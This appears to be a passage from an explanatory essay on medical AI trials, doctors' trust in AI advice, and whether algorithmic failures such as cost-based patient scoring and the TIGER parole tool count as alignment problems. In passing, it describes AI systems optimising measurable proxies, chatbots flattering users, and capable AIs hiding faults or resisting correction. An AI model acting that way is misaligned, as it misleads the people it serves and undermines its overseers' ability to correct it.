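The reported agreement of 60 percent counts every scan the software rejected as a disagreement. The software and the cardiologists agreed on 82 percent of the scans that both assessed, but mostly on healthy patients. Of the 115 scans that the cardiologists read as showing disease and the software accepted, the software rated only 38 as high-risk. The comparison doesn't show which was right. The two also assessed slightly different things, because the software estimates whether an artery is at least 70 percent narrowed, while the cardiologists looked for abnormal movement of the heart wall.

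Mahdavi and colleagues also surveyed 61 British consultants about AI tools in general. On average, the consultants said they would need to be 65 to 69 percent sure of their own diagnosis to ignore a tool that contradicted it. When a tool disagreed with them, they would most often order more tests, which could catch mistakes but would also add cost and sometimes risk. Consultants who trusted AI more wanted to be surer of their diagnosis before overruling it. This seems sensible, since advice from a source you trust should be harder to dismiss, though Mahdavi and colleagues call it paradoxical.

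The survey's sample was small and came from a paid online panel. Only about half the respondents used AI in their work, and their answers concern imagined cases. The preprint dates the survey to 2023. Doctors may pay less attention to AI advice in practice than they say they do. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, cardiologists misdiagnosed a severe narrowing of a heart valve 20.6 percent of the time, while the software identified every case. The software's advice barely changed their diagnoses, especially among the most experienced, but with it they agreed with each other more and finished faster.

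### Whether this is the alignment problem

Some alignment researchers support Christian's view that parole classifiers and large language models are parts of one project. In a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*, Paul Christiano argued that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure than goals people care about. One of his examples was reducing reported crimes instead of preventing crime. He expected the gap to do more damage as systems became more capable. On this view, a health system that sends help to expensive patients instead of sick ones is an early, mild case of the same failure.

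Other researchers think this leaves out too much. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe used the vocabulary of the 2016 research agenda to study real AI failures. They found that the vocabulary described some of the failures, but that a full account also had to include the people and organisations around the system. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Raji describes the weakness of medical benchmarks as a measurement problem found throughout machine learning, in which developers claim more for a test than it can support.

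Narayanan (2025), one of the four critics of predictive optimization, emphasizes institutions in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed, and defendants would still struggle to challenge their scores. Narayanan would therefore study the whole organisation and ask, "How should we design algorithmic bureaucracies?"

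One way to judge the dispute is to ask what would have prevented each failure. A better training objective would have largely fixed the score that picked patients by cost, so Christiano's description fits it well. The description also fits chatbots that give in to a caregiver's wishes, if training on human approval is the cause. But no change to TIGER's objective would have saved Calvin Alexander's parole hearing. TIGER was built to predict reoffending, and Alexander lost his hearing because lawmakers turned a tool for choosing who gets counselling into a condition of parole.

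Alignment researchers worry that a capable AI might hide its faults or resist correction. A parole formula can do neither. Its faults persist because a company keeps the formula secret or an agency lacks the resources to replace it.
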